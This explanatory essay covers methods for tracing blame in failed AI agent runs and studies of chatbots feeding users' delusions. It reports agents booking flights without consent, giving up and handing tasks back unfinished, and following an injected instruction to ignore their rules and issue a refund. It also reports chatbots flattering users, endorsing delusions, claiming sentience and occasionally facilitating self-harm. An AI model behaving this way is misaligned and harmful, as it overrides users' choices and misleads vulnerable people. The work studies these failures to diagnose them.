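Each version of the case so far has had one error, but real traces often contain several, and some errors make others more likely. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) maps these links between types of error. It uses 148 traces from the TRAIL collection, in which agents research questions or repair software, and 393 conversations between agents from the MAST collection.

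The researchers drew a link from error A to error B if A usually came first and B was more common in traces that contained A. They then removed links that the others made redundant. To test each remaining link, they had a model rewrite the step containing A to remove the error, then continued the run from there with the original tool results. They kept the link if this reduced the rate of B by more than 15 percentage points.

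Twelve of the 13 links in TRAIL passed, as did 11 of the 23 in MAST. One of the MAST links runs from an agent acting against its own stated reasoning to the agent stopping before the task is finished. Some of this evidence is weak, because a link could pass based on a single rerun. The MAST conversations couldn't be rerun, so a model wrote the continuations, and in about 70% of those trials the judge couldn't observe an effect.

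Hou and colleagues then gave a model the map, including some links based only on correlation, and asked it to list the errors in each trace. In a second pass, they asked it about errors that the map suggested but the model hadn't listed. The F1 scores below combine the share of real errors that the model found with the share of its reports that were correct.

| GPT-5 on | F1 without the map | F1 with EDGE | Right error in the right place, with EDGE |
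|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL, research questions | 50.8 | 53.0 | 36.1% |
| TRAIL, software repair | 43.1 | 63.3 | 1.6% |
| MAST | 31.5 | 35.9 | Not measured |

The map helped most of the models, though Gemini 2.5 Flash got worse on the research questions. Hou and colleagues had built the map from the same traces they tested it on, so they repeated the test with two models on traces they had held back. The scores still rose by 1.9 to 12.4 points.

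Correct links explain only part of the gain. On software repair, the open model GPT-oss-120B scored 22.1 without a map, 30.1 with EDGE's map, and 35.3 with a map of randomly chosen links. Part of the benefit may come from asking the model to look again. But on the research questions, EDGE's map beat the random one, 37.2 to 30.6.

The bigger problem for assigning blame is locating the errors. On software repair, GPT-5 became much better at naming the types of error in a trace but could almost never locate them, and without a location nobody can tell which party made the error. The links also describe patterns across many traces. An airline might learn from them that one unconfirmed booking tends to lead to another, as T4 may have led to T6, and decide to prevent the first. But to test whether T4 led to T6 in this conversation, the airline would have to change T4 and rerun the conversation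 from there.

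## Testing whether the first departure caused the failure

A monitor that checks the rebooking conversation against the airline's protocol puts the first departure at T4, where the assistant booked the 9 a.m. flight without the user's agreement. This doesn't show that T4 caused the dispute over the $155, because the monitor only compared each turn with the rules. To find out whether it did, someone has to work out how the conversation would have gone if the assistant had asked again.

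### Breaking a rule and causing harm

Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015), in *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, use the film *Flight* to illustrate the difference between breaking a rule and causing a failure. A pilot drinks and takes cocaine before flying an airliner, which then goes into a dive. The pilot broke the rules, but the plane dived because the maintenance staff had failed to replace a part. The researchers note that breaking a rule and causing harm by breaking one deserve different punishments. A pilot who flies drunk might lose their licence, while someone whose rule-breaking killed passengers might go to prison.

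An action can also be necessary for a failure without being wrong. Künnemann, Garg and Backes (2021) point out in *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting* that an attack on a network may depend on a server that hands out public keys, even though the server followed the protocol exactly. Similarly, everything later in a conversation depends on the customer's first message, so changing that message will often change the outcome, whether or not the customer did anything wrong.

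### The but-for test

The simplest test of causation is to ask whether the harm would still have happened without the departure. Suppose the assistant had asked again at T4. If the customer would then have noticed the 9 a.m. departure time and objected, there would have been no dispute, so T4 was a cause.

This test gives the wrong answer when either of two departures would have been enough to cause the failure. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) mentions a standard example from criminal law, in which someone poisons a victim and someone else shoots the victim before the poison works. The victim would have died even without the shot, so under this test the shooter did not cause the death.

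Suppose that in the rebooking case the booking system had also charged $180 for the $80 flight. The customer would still have disputed the price if the assistant had booked the evening flight, and would still have disputed the flight if the system had charged the right price. By the but-for test, then, neither the assistant nor the booking system caused the dispute.

One remedy is to describe the harm more exactly. The shot caused a death by shooting, and the assistant caused a dispute about the time of the flight. Künnemann and colleagues mention this approach but don't use it, because choosing the descriptions relies on intuition.

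Another remedy is to correct everyone at once. In *Programs as Actual Causes*, Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015) first ask whether the harm disappears when every party follows the protocol. If it does, they look for a smallest group whose actual conduct brings the harm back while everyone else follows the protocol. In the example with two faults, either the assistant's booking or the wrong price alone is enough to bring the dispute back.

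### Definitions built for accountability

Researchers in computer security needed definitions that a program could apply to a protocol. In *Accountability* (2010), Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt proposed one for tasks such as voting, auctions and contract signing. It relies on a judge, a procedure that names parties when the protocol fails to achieve one of its goals. The judge must be fair, which means it names only parties that really deviated. It must also be complete, which means that when a goal fails, it blames the parties required by a policy written for that protocol.

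The judge may name several parties without settling which of them did it. *Dispute Resolution in Voting* (2020) says this happens in Helios, an online voting system, when a voter claims the system recorded a ballot incorrectly. The definition doesn't guarantee a clear verdict between the voter and the authorities. Kuesters and colleagues also proposed a version that avoids unclear verdicts by ignoring voters who claim they never received a required confirmation. An airline could get clear verdicts the same way, by ignoring customers who claim they never said yes, but the verdicts would always favour the airline.

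The policy is another weak point. Künnemann and colleagues (2021) argue that when several parties misbehave together, such a policy is incomplete, is unfair, or already contains the method for finding the culprits that the definition was supposed to test.

Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes replace the policy with a causal test. A group of parties caused a violation if it meets three conditions:

1. The violation occurred, and the parties in the group deviated from the protocol.
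2. The violation would still have occurred if those parties had deviated and everyone else had followed the protocol.
3. No smaller group meets the first two conditions.

In their example, any two people can reveal a secret together, but nobody can reveal it alone. If A and B reveal it, neither person's deviation was enough by itself, so the cause is the group {A, B}. If A and C also reveal a second secret, the verdict contains two groups, {A, B} and {A, C}. The verdict shows who acted together, which a list of three names would not.

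These conditions also give a sensible answer when both the booking and the price are wrong. Either fault alone is enough to cause a dispute, so the verdict is that the assistant and the booking system are separate causes.

The second condition is hard to test because it depends on what would have happened in a situation that never arose. Künnemann and colleagues describe a hospital where a doctor can obtain another doctor's patient records either by signing a request alone or by signing one that the chief of medicine approves. Suppose that a doctor and the chief misuse the second way together. The doctor could have done the same damage alone by the first way, so only the doctor meets the conditions, and the chief is cleared. But they actually used the second way, so the imagined case has to resemble the real one, for instance by using the same kind of request. Künnemann and colleagues report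 that causation researchers agree that some restriction is necessary but disagree about which one.

### Which steps of the log mattered

The definition by Künnemann and colleagues identifies parties, whereas *Program Actions as Actual Causes* identifies the individual steps that caused a violation. It first finds a smallest opening part of the log that guarantees the violation, then removes the steps whose content made no difference.

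The paper illustrates this with a short program and the rule that nobody may send the number 1. The program sets *x* to 1, *y* to 2 and *z* to 3, then sends *x*. The first stage keeps all four steps, because they come before the violation or are part of it. The second stage removes the steps that set *y* and *z*.

In a longer example, a user wants to check whether a public key belongs to a server. The user asks three notaries and accepts the key if at least two vouch for it. All three lie, and the user sends a password to an attacker. The user needed all three replies before deciding, but two lies were enough to cause the failure. Datta and colleagues call the remaining reply a "progress enabler", a step that had to happen but could have had any content. Any of the three replies could be the extra one, so the method finds three alternative causes, each leaving out a different notary.

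If the violation is the unconfirmed booking at T4, the first stage keeps T1 to T4 and drops the rest. The second stage has to keep T3, because some other replies would have contained a yes, which would have allowed the booking. The method would therefore count T3 as part of the cause, although the protocol let the customer give any reply. The user in the notary example is also part of the cause, despite having done nothing wrong. Datta and colleagues treat such findings as a starting point for blame and leave a later step to clear the parties who don't deserve it.

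### Rerunning the conversation

All these definitions suit protocols whose possible outcomes someone can work out by analysis. Nobody can do that for a language model, which might ask again at T4 on one run and book the flight on the next. But the airline can run the model many times and count how often each outcome occurs.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes open-source software that does this. It treats the run as a causal model, which specifies what each part of the run depends on. The messages so far determine how likely the agent is to take each possible action. The action determines the tool's result, and the complete run determines the outcome. To test a step, the software changes it and lets everything after it follow. For step *k*, the procedure is as follows:

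1. Restore exactly what the model had before step *k*, including the system prompt, the list of tools and all earlier messages.
2. Discard the recorded action and let the same model choose again.
3. Let the agent continue to the end of the task.
4. Score the outcome from 0 (good) to 1 (bad).
5. Repeat this many times and compare the results with the original run.

If each outcome is simply good or bad, the effect of step *k* is

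effect(*k*) = P(bad | original run) − P(bad | step *k* chosen again)

The software can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier messages, or switch to a different model from step *k* onwards.

In Shah's example, a support agent receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but the agent has already decided by then, so rerunning only the steps after the decision would rarely prevent the refund.

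Letting the model choose again measures how much the outcome depends on chance at that step, which is a drawback when assigning fault. Suppose the assistant books without permission 99 times out of 100 when a customer is annoyed. Choosing again at T4 will almost always produce another unconfirmed booking, so the measured effect will be close to zero. The method is therefore least able to detect the mistakes the assistant makes most consistently. To test whether a breach of a known rule mattered, the airline should force the correct action instead.

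A replay may differ from the original run even if nobody has changed anything, so Shah's software reports how often the original actions recur. The agent mustn't make real bookings while it replays old conversations, and Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools. An airline would need a copy of its booking system with the flights and prices from the day of the original conversation. Shah checked the method only on small artificial models with known causes, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works on real disputes.

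### Later steps get a second chance

When the software reruns a step, it also reruns everything after it, so a harmless step can appear to have caused the failure. Suppose a run has three steps, and the outcome depends only on the second, where the agent goes wrong half the time. If the run failed, rerunning it from the first step would succeed half the time, even though the first step has no effect on the outcome.

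| Step chosen again | Other steps that run afresh | Bad outcomes | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Steps 2 and 3 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Step 2 | Step 3 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Step 3 | None | 100% | 0 |

Step 1 seems as important as step 2 only because rerunning it gives the agent another attempt at step 2. Shah therefore chooses the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, which here is step 2. Shah calls this the point of commitment because the outcome no longer changes after it.

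This rule is a good way to find the last chance to save a run, but the step it finds may not be the one that deserves the blame. If one agent makes an error and a second agent has a fair chance of catching it but doesn't, the rule selects the second agent and leaves out the first agent's error, even if that error was much worse.

### When two steps fail together

Testing one step at a time also gives misleading results when a failure requires two errors. Shah tested this with an artificial run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The reported totals imply that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when rerun. Both went wrong in the original run.

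Rerunning the first step also reruns the second, so the chance of failure falls from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Rerunning only the second step lowers the chance to 0.3, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, although no change can reduce the chance of failure by more than 0.91.

The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this double counting. It adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the result. Here, adding a step means keeping it as it was in the failed run and rerunning the steps not yet added.

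| Steps fixed as they were | Chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| One of the two | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

A step raises the chance by 0.21 if it joins first (from 0.09 to 0.30) and by 0.70 if it joins second (from 0.30 to 1.00). Each step's value is the average of these increases, 0.455, and the two steps' values add up to exactly 0.91. Shah's software used random sampling to estimate these values at 0.44 and 0.45, and estimated about 0 for a third step that played no part.

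The software has to sample because the number of combinations doubles with every turn. Seven turns have 128 combinations, and 20 turns have more than a million. Equal scores don't by themselves mean equal blame. If a customer's vague request and an assistant's hasty booking each score 0.455, it doesn't follow that the bill should be split in half.

### The earliest decisive error

Many studies of failed agents use a simpler definition. As *ReCast* states it, a step is a decisive error if replacing the action with a feasible correction, and running on from there, turns the failure into a success. The root cause is the earliest such step:

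*t*\* = min { *t* : correcting step *t* makes the run succeed }

In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) use the same definition and note that a run can contain several decisive errors. They choose the earliest because that is the convention in Who&When, the collection of failed runs they test their method on. They also don't rerun anything. A language model judges whether a repair would have worked, much as human experts did when labelling the collection.

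This definition is too loose about what counts as a "correction". At T2 the assistant could have asked "Morning or evening?", and the customer would probably have answered "Evening". T2 would then be the assistant's earliest decisive error, even though offering a flight broke none of the airline's rules. With hindsight, an investigator can find a better question for the assistant to ask near the start of almost any failed conversation. It would be fairer to allow only corrections that the assistant had reason to make at the time.

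The definition also treats success as yes or no. If an agent completes a task half the time without the correction, one successful rerun doesn't show that the correction helped.

*ReCast* considers only the model's actions as candidates, so it can never identify a user's turn as the cause of the failure. It would therefore be no use in a dispute between a customer and an airline over which of them was at fault.

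### Twenty replays of the rebooking case

Suppose the airline replays the conversation 20 times in each of four versions. A simulated customer who wants the evening flight writes any customer messages the replay needs. The unchanged version keeps T1 to T4 and continues from T5. In each of the other three, the airline rewrites one turn and regenerates everything after it. The counts in this example are invented.

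| Version | Disputes in 20 replays | Share | Effect | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 | 0.90 | | |
| T4: the assistant asks again | 4 | 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| T3: the customer says yes | 16 | 0.80 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | −0.13 to 0.33 |
| T1: the customer names the evening flight | 1 | 0.05 | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 | 0.58 to 0.93 |

The first departure did matter in this example. When the assistant asks again at T4, most of the disputes disappear.

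But T1 had the largest effect, although it broke no rule. This shows that the missing time was the most useful thing to fix. The customer still isn't responsible, because they had no duty to name a time. Since the airline can't control what customers write at T1, it can have the assistant ask about the time at T2.

If the customer says yes at T3, the assistant has permission to book at T4, so the first departure disappears. But 16 of the 20 conversations still end in a dispute, because the customer still has the wrong flight. The missing yes therefore didn't cause the disputes. Asking again helped because it showed the customer the words "9 a.m." a second time.

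This also limits what the accountability definitions can explain. *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants* (Morio and Künnemann, 2020) states the assumption behind the three conditions, that the goal holds if everyone follows the protocol. Otherwise, the protocol or the goal is flawed. If some of those 16 disputes arose even though the assistant also confirmed the second change, following the rules doesn't prevent disputes. The definitions could then explain why a booking was made without a yes, but not why a dispute arose.

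Twenty replays are too few to rank T1 above T4 with any confidence. The difference between one dispute and four could easily be chance, and the airline would need about 75 replays of each version to distinguish rates of 5% and 20% reliably. The small effect of T3 may also be chance.

The comparison for T1 also has the second-chance problem. Changing T1 reruns T2, T3 and T4, so some disputes may have disappeared only because the assistant asked again this time. The airline can check this by keeping the customer's original T1 and rerunning everything after it. If 17 of those 20 replays end in a dispute, the customer's wording accounts for 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80, which is still the largest effect. If only 9 do, the wording accounts for 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, and the rest of the original 0.85 comes from giving the assistant another try.

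The rules for choosing a single turn also give different results here. Among the three turns that the airline changed, T4 is the latest with a clear effect, so it is the point of commitment. T1 is the earliest turn whose correction usually prevents the dispute, so it would be the root cause if users' turns were candidates. Both rules use the same replays but answer different questions, so the airline should choose one before it sees the counts.

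### Nobody can rerun the customer

The airline can rerun the assistant on the same messages to measure how often it books without a yes. Because the customer now knows how the conversation ended, the airline can't repeat the test with them. It can put a yes into T3 and study what follows, but it can't measure how likely this customer was to say yes.

This affects the assistant's turns too, because when the assistant asks again at T4, a language model writes the customer's reply. The 0.70 for T4 therefore partly measures the simulated customer's behavior, and simulated customers don't always behave like real ones.

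The simulated customer also needs a goal. In the 20 replays, that goal was to book the evening flight from the start, as T5 suggests. But the real customer may have changed their mind after the booking. In that case, the replay at T1 tests a message that the customer had no reason to write, and the 0.85 is not evidence about this dispute. The airline should run the replays with both versions of the customer. If the answer changes, it depends on whether the customer changed their mind, which the trace doesn't record.

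The choice of model for the simulated customer can also matter. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested programs that detect failed customer-service runs. One program, which compared the text of each run with that of successful runs, scored 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.55 when a smaller open model did, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The study tested detection, not replay, but this drop is a good reason to repeat a replay with more than one simulated customer.

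The airline could instead run an experiment on real customers. The assistant would ask half of them "Morning or evening?" before offering a flight, and the airline would compare how many in each half later dispute a charge. This would show whether asking the question prevents disputes in general, but not whether it would have prevented this one.

### Most failures in one test had no point of no return

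A replay doesn't need a simulated customer if it only tracks the state of the booking system. Naagarajan and Streif used τ-bench, where success depends on the final contents of a database. For each failed run, they knew which changes the agent should have made. They stopped the run at every step and checked whether those changes would still produce the right result. If the changes would have worked before a step but not after it, that step had made success impossible.

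| Domain | Failed runs | Runs with such a step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 154 | 56 | 36.4% |
| Retail | 442 | 10 | 2.3% |
| Both | 596 | 66 | 11.1% |

In the other 530 runs, the task was still possible when the agent stopped. Naagarajan and Streif call these failures omissions. Typically, the agent did some or none of the work and then politely transferred the customer to a human.

T4 in the rebooking case would probably count as a point of no return. Once the assistant had spent $80 on the wrong flight, it couldn't move the customer to the evening flight within the $100 limit unless the airline refunded the first charge.

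An omission has no equivalent of T4, because the agent could still have completed the task after any turn before the end. If every failure in a dataset must be labeled with a decisive step anyway, the label has to follow a convention. Naagarajan and Streif put it on the step where the agent gave up, which is usually the last. In three sets that consisted mainly of omissions, always choosing the last step, regardless of content, was right for 67% to 96% of the failures. In a smaller group of runs, when the researchers kept only the 38 failures with a verified step, the best rule that ignored content scored 44%, compared with 43% for random guessing. A method that scores well at finding the decisive step may therefore have learned only where the labels usually are.

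Those 89% of failures can still have causes. If an agent gives up when continuing would have succeeded, then giving up caused the failure under the but-for test. In such a case, the investigator should ask whose move it was when the work stopped, rather than search for a turn that ruined the task. Investigators can determine whose move it was if the protocol sets deadlines.

The 11.1% also comes from a single weak agent. It ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and failed 596 of 660 runs. The share varies enormously with the agent and the task:

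| Agent and task | Failed runs | Runs with a point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, airline | 30 | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, retail (τ²-bench) | 60 | 63.3% |
| GPT-4.1, telecoms (τ²-bench) | 199 | 87.4% |
| CoderForge-32B, software repair | 198 | 7.6% |

The definition of "impossible" can also change the result. In the figure for software repair, a run counts as lost if the program fails its tests after someone applies the standard repair. When the researchers instead counted a run as lost whenever that repair no longer fitted the code, the share of lost runs rose to 52.4%.

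Other traces have too many candidates for the cause of the failure. Naagarajan and Streif also examined 143 traces from the TRAIL collection, in which people had marked every error they found. 81% of the traces had more than one marked error, and the average was four per trace. For such a trace, an investigator should list each turn that changed the outcome, with the size of its effect and the margin of error, instead of choosing one.

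## Judging conversations that drift gradually

A program that checked the two charges in the rebooking case separately would approve both, because only their total exceeds the customer's limit. The airline could fix this by keeping a running total, but many conversations that go wrong gradually have no amounts to add.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who discussed physics with a chatbot. The chatbot explained something incorrectly, and the user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. When the user decided to notify space agencies, the chatbot flattered them for it. This log would pass a protocol designed to detect unconfirmed bookings, because the protocol has no rule about flattery or incorrect physics. Conversations like this have led to lawsuits and are probably the best-documented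 examples of gradual drift.

### The logs of 19 users

The study covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose relatives reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by AI. The researchers left out logs in languages other than English, files they couldn't easily process, and logs without signs of delusion. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Where the model was recorded, it was usually OpenAI's GPT-4o.

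The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote codes, which are labels for kinds of behaviour by users or chatbots. They started with 53 codes and ended with 28. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted. The table gives some of the results, averaged across the 19 users.

| Behaviour | Share of chatbot's messages | Share of user's messages |
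|---|---|---|
| Affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | No such code |
| Brings up awakening, emergence or similar themes | 41.7% | 19.3% |
| Gives the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% | No such code |
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 15.5% |
| Claims or implies that the chatbot is sentient | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| Expresses friendship | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 5.8% |
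| Dismisses evidence against the user's view | 2.7% | No such code |

The chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as the users did. That doesn't show that the chatbots introduced the delusions, since a chatbot could reach this rate just by repeatedly returning to something the user had said once.

To check the model's labels, the researchers coded 560 messages themselves, with three people reading each one. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.613 among the humans and 0.566 between the model and the human majority. In the half of the sample drawn at random, the model applied a code 49 times and the human majority only 25 times, so the percentages in the table may be far too high. The error also varies by code: people confirmed 13 of 14 messages that the model had labelled as claiming sentience, but only 4 of 13 labelled as giving grand significance.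 For endorsing a delusion, they confirmed 9 of 12 chatbot messages and 8 of 12 user messages, so the comparison between chatbot and user is probably more reliable than either figure alone.

The sample can't show how common these spirals are, because everyone in it had already reported harm. It also has no comparison group. A chatbot may affirm the user in 65% of its messages in long, harmless conversations too, and Moore and colleagues warn that their codes don't separate delusional chats from ordinary ones. The researchers also kept only one branch of each ChatGPT conversation, so a reply that the user read and then replaced may be missing from the logs.

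An investigator can judge a reply that encourages or facilitates self-harm without reading the thousand messages before it or working out how the conversation drifted. After the 69 messages in these logs in which users expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to harm themselves, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The second figure is shaky, because people confirmed only 3 of 10 messages that had been given that label by the model that labeled the messages.

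### How to measure which side follows the other

An investigator can check whether one side's behaviour tends to follow the other's by comparing how often it occurs just after the other's behaviour with how often it occurs otherwise. In an invented example, the assistant opens with a greeting and each side then takes 200 turns.

| Behaviour | Trigger | After the trigger | Otherwise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
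| Assistant affirms a false belief | User has just stated one | 12 of 40 turns (30%) | 8 of 160 turns (5%) | 6 |
| User states a false belief | Assistant has just flattered the user | 36 of 150 turns (24%) | 4 of 50 turns (8%) | 3 |

Both ratios are well above 1, which suggests that each side influences the other. But the user's influence isn't necessarily twice the assistant's, because the two rows measure different behaviours and the increases (25 and 16 percentage points) are closer together than the ratios.

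The ratios also don't show who began. The assistant affirmed a false belief eight times when the user hadn't just stated one, and the user stated one four times without having just been flattered. The table would be the same whichever of these 12 turns came first, or if a belief stated after some early flattery came before them all. To find out who began, the investigator has to read the trace in order.

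Even the word "influence" may be too strong, because both sides can become more delusional in the same part of a conversation without reacting to each other. Suppose each side makes delusional remarks in 5% of its turns in a calm first half and 40% in a heated second half, regardless of what the other says. The assistant's rate would still be 36% after a delusional user message and 19% otherwise, a ratio of almost 2.

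This is a problem for the ratios in the real logs. Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. After a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. "As usual" here means the average over all the logs. Some users had romantic conversations and others talked about physics, which would produce a high ratio for romance even if neither the user nor the chatbot were responding to the previous message.

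The researchers also found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the AI, as after other messages at the same relative position. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have talked longer and also expressed their attachment.

### Influence that fades at different speeds

A better method takes account of what each side was already doing. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, applied one to the same 19 users. In their statistical model, every delusional message gives a push towards further delusional messages, and the push then fades:

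push after *n* turns = *β* × e^(−*λn*)

Here *β* is the initial strength and *λ* is the speed of fading. Pushes from several messages add up. There are four paths, since each side can influence both itself and the other. The researchers measured the pushes in log-odds, which convert into multipliers on the odds that a message is delusional. The table shows these multipliers for a single earlier message, based on the researchers' average estimates. It counts the turns of the party being influenced.

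| Path | *β* | *λ* | Multiplier after 1 turn | Multiplier after 3 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 3.51 | 1.06 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 1.70 | 1.10 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.60 | 1.74 |
| User to themselves | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.13 | 1.53 |

A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot, but the effect almost disappears within three turns. The chatbot's effect on the user starts weaker and fades more slowly. Over whole conversations, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, at nearly three times the average of any other influence. Laban and colleagues attributed failures in ordinary tasks to a similar reliance on earlier answers.

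Mehta and colleagues also tested whether chatbots only echo their users by removing their model's path from chatbot to user. The model then fit the logs much worse, with a test statistic of 2,988, where chance alone would give about 3. This is good evidence against a pure echo, but with 390,447 messages even a modest influence would produce a huge statistic.

The test relies on Granger causality, which measures whether one side's past messages improve a prediction of the other side's next message beyond what the other side's own past messages predict. The researchers acknowledge that something outside the record could drive both sides. For example, a user who sleeps badly for a week might write stranger messages and get stranger replies. An experiment could settle the matter, but it would mean trying to make people delusional. The researchers also measured only what followed endorsements,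 so their results don't show how users respond when a chatbot disagrees.

### What other studies found about the order

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied a much broader sample of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In 0.076% of the sample, or about 1 in 1,300 conversations, Claude did something that could severely distort the user's beliefs, such as confirming a delusion or making up information.

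In conversations that could moderately or severely distort beliefs, the user usually asked for validation, Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer. Claude rarely invented the false belief outright. Most of these conversations escalated, whereas those where users asked for moral verdicts or scripts to follow mostly stayed at the same level. Drift therefore seems more typical of false beliefs than of reliance on AI in general.

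This puts the user's turn first, but the evidence is weaker than a count of turns would be. To protect users' privacy, the researchers worked from summaries that a language model wrote about groups of similar conversations. They also looked at each conversation separately, so a user who arrived with a belief may have picked it up from Claude in an earlier one. In its own account of the study, Anthropic writes that the problem comes from people "voluntarily ceding" their judgement, "and Claude obliging rather than redirecting". Anthropic has an obvious interest in attributing the problem to users, though its account also faults Claude.

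*The Assistant Axis* (2026) instead measures drift using the model's internal activity. The researchers compared this activity when a model acts as a normal assistant with its activity when it plays other characters, such as a ghost or a hermit. They used the difference as a scale on which to place any reply. They then had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with three open models. The models stayed close to their normal character when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The user messages that preceded replies far from the normal character included emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature.

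The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the one before. The researchers conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on its previous position. This seems to conflict with the strong self-influence that Mehta and colleagues found. But the messages in a therapy-like conversation all resemble each other, so the latest one may predict the reply largely because it indicates what kind of conversation it is. The two studies also measured different things, and only one involved real users.

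In one case from the same paper, a user insisted that the model Qwen was conscious and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the researchers replayed the same user messages while keeping Qwen's internal activity within its normal range, it no longer reinforced the delusion. The user's messages alone therefore didn't determine the reply.

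Tests with a fixed script measure only how the assistant responds. They can't show who starts a spiral, because that is set in advance. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), for example, the scripted user grows steadily more delusional and at one point asks whether the assistant is different from other algorithms.

### Newer models given the same histories

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 users who had experienced delusional spirals. Most stretches had close to 20 messages. At each user message, the new model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply, which another model judged. The test then returned to the original transcript for the next turn. The table gives the rate of four behaviours taken together: endorsing delusions, claiming sentience, claiming impossible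 abilities, and bringing up mystical themes.

| Source of the replies | Rate |
|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

The original rate isn't a fair baseline, because the researchers had picked these stretches for their bad replies. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies, yet it improved on that rate just by being run again. Part of the difference may come from instructions and stored memories that the test couldn't reproduce. GPT-5.4 is still a large improvement compared with the 50.3%. Newer and larger models weren't always better, though. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship-building behaviour, such as romantic interest, at a rate of 27.0%, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these rates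 are a guide to the range rather than to today's products.

Failures were more common with longer histories. Adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for how often it appeared in earlier replies. With 350 more messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. An investigator who replays only the last few turns of a long conversation may therefore find no fault with a model that would have failed with the full history.

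The wide range of rates is further evidence that users don't dictate the replies. But the next user message in the transcript is always a reply to the old chatbot, so the test can't show whether a better reply would have stopped the spiral. The test also puts each new model in the middle of a conversation that the model might never have reached on its own.

### Does the assistant have to keep correcting the user?

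One view is that the user brings the belief and the assistant reflects it. People had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots existed. Users in the Claude study asked for validation, and in the analysis by Mehta and colleagues, a user's message had the strongest immediate effect. Mehta and colleagues also point out that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, so the user might have ended up with the same belief whatever the assistant wrote.

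Even if all of this is true, it doesn't make the user the first to depart from the expected course. The norms of ordinary conversation allow people to hold a false belief and to tell a chatbot about it. The view is about causation. If it's right, the assistant's replies may have made little difference, but they could still have been wrong.

The other view is that the assistant has a continuing duty to correct false beliefs, so each time it affirms one is a new departure. The severity scale that Sharma and colleagues use in the Claude study comes close to such a duty. An assistant that corrects misunderstandings gets the best rating, while failing to challenge a misperception is rated moderate and confirming a delusion severe. The research scale isn't binding, but a company could adopt something like it as a rule. An investigator could then find a first departure in a conversation that previously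 seemed to have none.

The wording of the duty determines which turns count as departures. In the invented example, the assistant affirmed a false belief 20 times. If the rule is "don't affirm false beliefs", each affirmation is a departure, starting with the first. If the rule is "correct every false belief", the assistant may also have departed in the 28 turns when the user stated a belief and the assistant neither affirmed nor corrected it.

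Whether 20 affirmations count as 20 faults is also open to question, because a chatbot's replies feed into its later ones and the first may have made the others much more likely. An engineer trying to repair the chatbot could reasonably count one fault with many consequences. For judging conduct, counting each affirmation separately seems better, because otherwise one early mistake would excuse everything after it. In one of the 19 logs, a user supplied articles and accounts from people they knew as evidence against a belief about AI sentience, and the chatbot dismissed them. The user had given the chatbot a good opportunity to correct the belief, regardless of who first raised it. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after a bad reply, which they would have to do to meet a continuing duty.

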